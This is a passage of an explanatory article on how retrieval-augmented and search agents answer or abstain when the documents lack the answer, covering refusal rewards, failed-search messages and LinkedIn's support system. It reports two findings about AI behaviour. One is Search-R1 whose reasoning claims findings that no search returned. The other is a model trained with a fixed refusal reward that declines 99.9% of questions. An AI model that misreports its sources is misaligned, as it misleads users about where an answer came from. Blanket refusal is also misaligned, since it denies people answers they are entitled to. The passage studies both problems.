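Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) later had more success in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps, starting with demonstrations from a larger model. When a tenth of these demonstrations ended in a refusal, the trained model declined 10.9% of questions, up from none, and its correct answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%. Adding more refusals barely increased how often it declined.

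They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training favors those that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong benchmarks do. If refusing earns a reward *r*, and the model has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns more on average than refusing only when *p* > *r*.

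A fixed reward for refusing can backfire. When the model started without demonstrations, a reward of only 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. It probably learned to refuse before it learned to search, because refusing was always rewarded while searching successfully was difficult.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set a separate reward for each question:

$$r(q)=1-p(q)^{\gamma}-P$$

Here *p*(*q*) is how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The adjustment *P* lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. Suppose γ is 0.2 and *P* is 0. If the earlier version got a question right 30% of the time, the reward for refusing is 1 − 0.3<sup>0.2</sup>, or 0.21, which is lower than the average reward for answering. If it got the question right 5% of the time,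 the reward for refusing is 0.45, which is higher than the average reward for answering.

The next results are averages over three collections for models that started with demonstrations. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
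| Set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

Both rewards prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. The fixed reward also reduced correct answers by 6.4 per 100, compared with only 2.3 for the reward set for each question.

That is a small drawback, though the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. Because the reward depends on how often the model got a question right, not on whether the retrieved text was sufficient, the model learns to decline difficult questions. That may not help with an easy question when the manual that answers it is missing. Developers who use a closed model through an online service usually can't train it this way.

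### Searching again

A basic RAG pipeline searches once, while an agent can read the results, rewrite the query and search again before it answers. Suppose the heater shop has a data sheet that lists heater B as HB-200 and uses the word "guarantee" instead of "warranty". A first search for "heater B warranty" returns heater A's manual. An agent that notices the manual is for the wrong product could then search for "HB-200 guarantee" and find the correct warranty period.

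If the store has nothing about heater B, each new query returns another set of off-topic chunks. The agent then has more chances to find one that looks like an answer.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the index they search doesn't contain the answer. They took 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and removed the articles that answered them from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The agents could search up to eight times, and their instructions allowed the answer "unknown". No passage they received contained the correct answer.

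The researchers also tried two remedies. One was an extra instruction to answer "unknown" if the search results did not support an answer. The other was a search tool that reported a failed search instead of returning irrelevant passages. The percentages below are averages over the two collections.

| Agent | Wrong, ordinary search | Abstained, ordinary search | Abstained, extra instruction | Abstained, failed-search message |
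|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 14% | 19% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 31% | 42% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 1% | 21% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 96% | 0% | Not tested | 1% |

With an ordinary search tool, every agent answered wrongly far more often than it abstained. About 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, so the agents often repeated near misses, as a basic pipeline does.

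The rates for the newest Claude models may not carry over to a company's private documents, because Opus 5.5 answered 41% of the questions correctly from memory and Sonnet 5.5 answered 32%, which they could not do with private material. About a quarter of Sonnet's runs ended without a final answer, and some of these may have amounted to refusals. The scoring also counted some correct answers as wrong because it required exact wording.

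More searching can reduce abstention. Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but its abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%.

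DeclineCraft found instead that retrieval increased abstention, probably because its questions were different. A model can often tell from the wording alone that nobody knows who won the 2030 World Cup, so searching only adds misleading text. But the wording doesn't reveal whether a store contains a particular *Minecraft* item, so a failed search gives the model useful information.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested ten models on multi-step questions that they should have refused because of a false premise, missing details or some other problem. Searching turned correct refusals into wrong responses more often than it turned wrong responses into correct refusals. Some of the failures were hallucinations, and in others the model used up its searches without reaching a decision.

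A long search is also a warning sign on answerable questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents on the same 830 questions. On questions that some agents got right and others got wrong, the agents that were right made 14 fewer searches on average. Agents that can't find the evidence keep looking, so limiting searches would not necessarily make them more accurate. But a developer could send a question to a person when the search runs unusually long.

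### Telling the agent that the search failed

Chandradevan and colleagues tested a failed-search message, which stated that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. It worked very well for the two Qwen3 models and fairly well for Haiku. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's abstention rate on the Natural Questions set from 34% to 70%.

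The message has to replace the irrelevant passages. When the tool instead returned the passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, Qwen3-8B and Haiku abstained on an average of 24% of questions, compared with 21% without the warning.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message and answered from memory. The extra instruction worked better for them, but even then they abstained on at most about a fifth of the questions. Developers therefore have to test these remedies on the model they will use.

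Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model whose training rewarded it only for correct answers. The message made it search more, but it still almost never abstained. In 72% of its wrong runs after such messages, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four failed searches, it wrote that it had found that Laertes's father was Polonius. A user who reads that reasoning may trust the answer more than a plain guess because the answer appears to come from a source, though the study did not measure how users react.

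The results for the message are also a best case, because the researchers knew which answers were missing and sent it every time. A real tool has to detect the failure itself. Qwen3-8B abstained on only 26% of the unanswerable questions with a detector based on BM25 scores. It abstained on 54% to 57% with a strict language-model judge, but the judge also rejected at least one search for about 30% of the answerable questions. The same judge lowered Haiku's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions from 54.0% to 45.3%.

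Another option is to add documents to the document store that record which information is missing. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated that the question was unanswerable. But adding ten such documents per question to the store raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search rarely ranked them highly. The heater shop might do better with a single note that it has no warranty information for heater B, since the note would closely match the customer's question.

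### LinkedIn's support system

A product can combine several of these remedies. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides when to search the company's help articles. Its instructions prioritize retrieved articles over the model's memory. Software rewrites the prompt automatically by combining and altering the prompts that scored best in tests.

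The researchers compared the full system with simpler ones on 100 past support interactions, running each several times. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 judged them.

| System | Hallucinated | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Agent that reasons between searches | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Agent using OpenAI's tool-calling system | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full LinkedIn system | Under 0.1% | 87.8% |

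Letting an agent control the search made little difference by itself. The full system hallucinated far less and gave more complete answers, so the improvement probably didn't come from refusing more often. Wang and colleagues credit the instructions that favor retrieved articles, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those instructions from that of the other changes.

A sample of 100 interactions is too small to support the figure of under 0.1%. Even if none of them had produced an error, the true rate on new interactions could be as high as about 3%. The difference from the simpler systems may still be real, but its size is uncertain.

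The measure can also miss the heater shop's error, because it counts a response as hallucinated only if the response includes a factual claim that can't be attributed to the retrieved articles. A system that follows its retrieved articles more closely could therefore score better and still give customers answers from the wrong article.

LinkedIn also ran a two-week test with live users, and the share of questions users resolved through self-service rose by 9.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that the new system was more useful than the old one. It is weaker evidence about how often the system gave answers drawn from the wrong article, because a user who believes such an answer may also leave without contacting a person.

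LinkedIn's design labels each document with its product, language and date, so the search can exclude articles about other products. The published comparison does not test these labels separately. A better test would count how often an answer uses an article about the product the user asked about.
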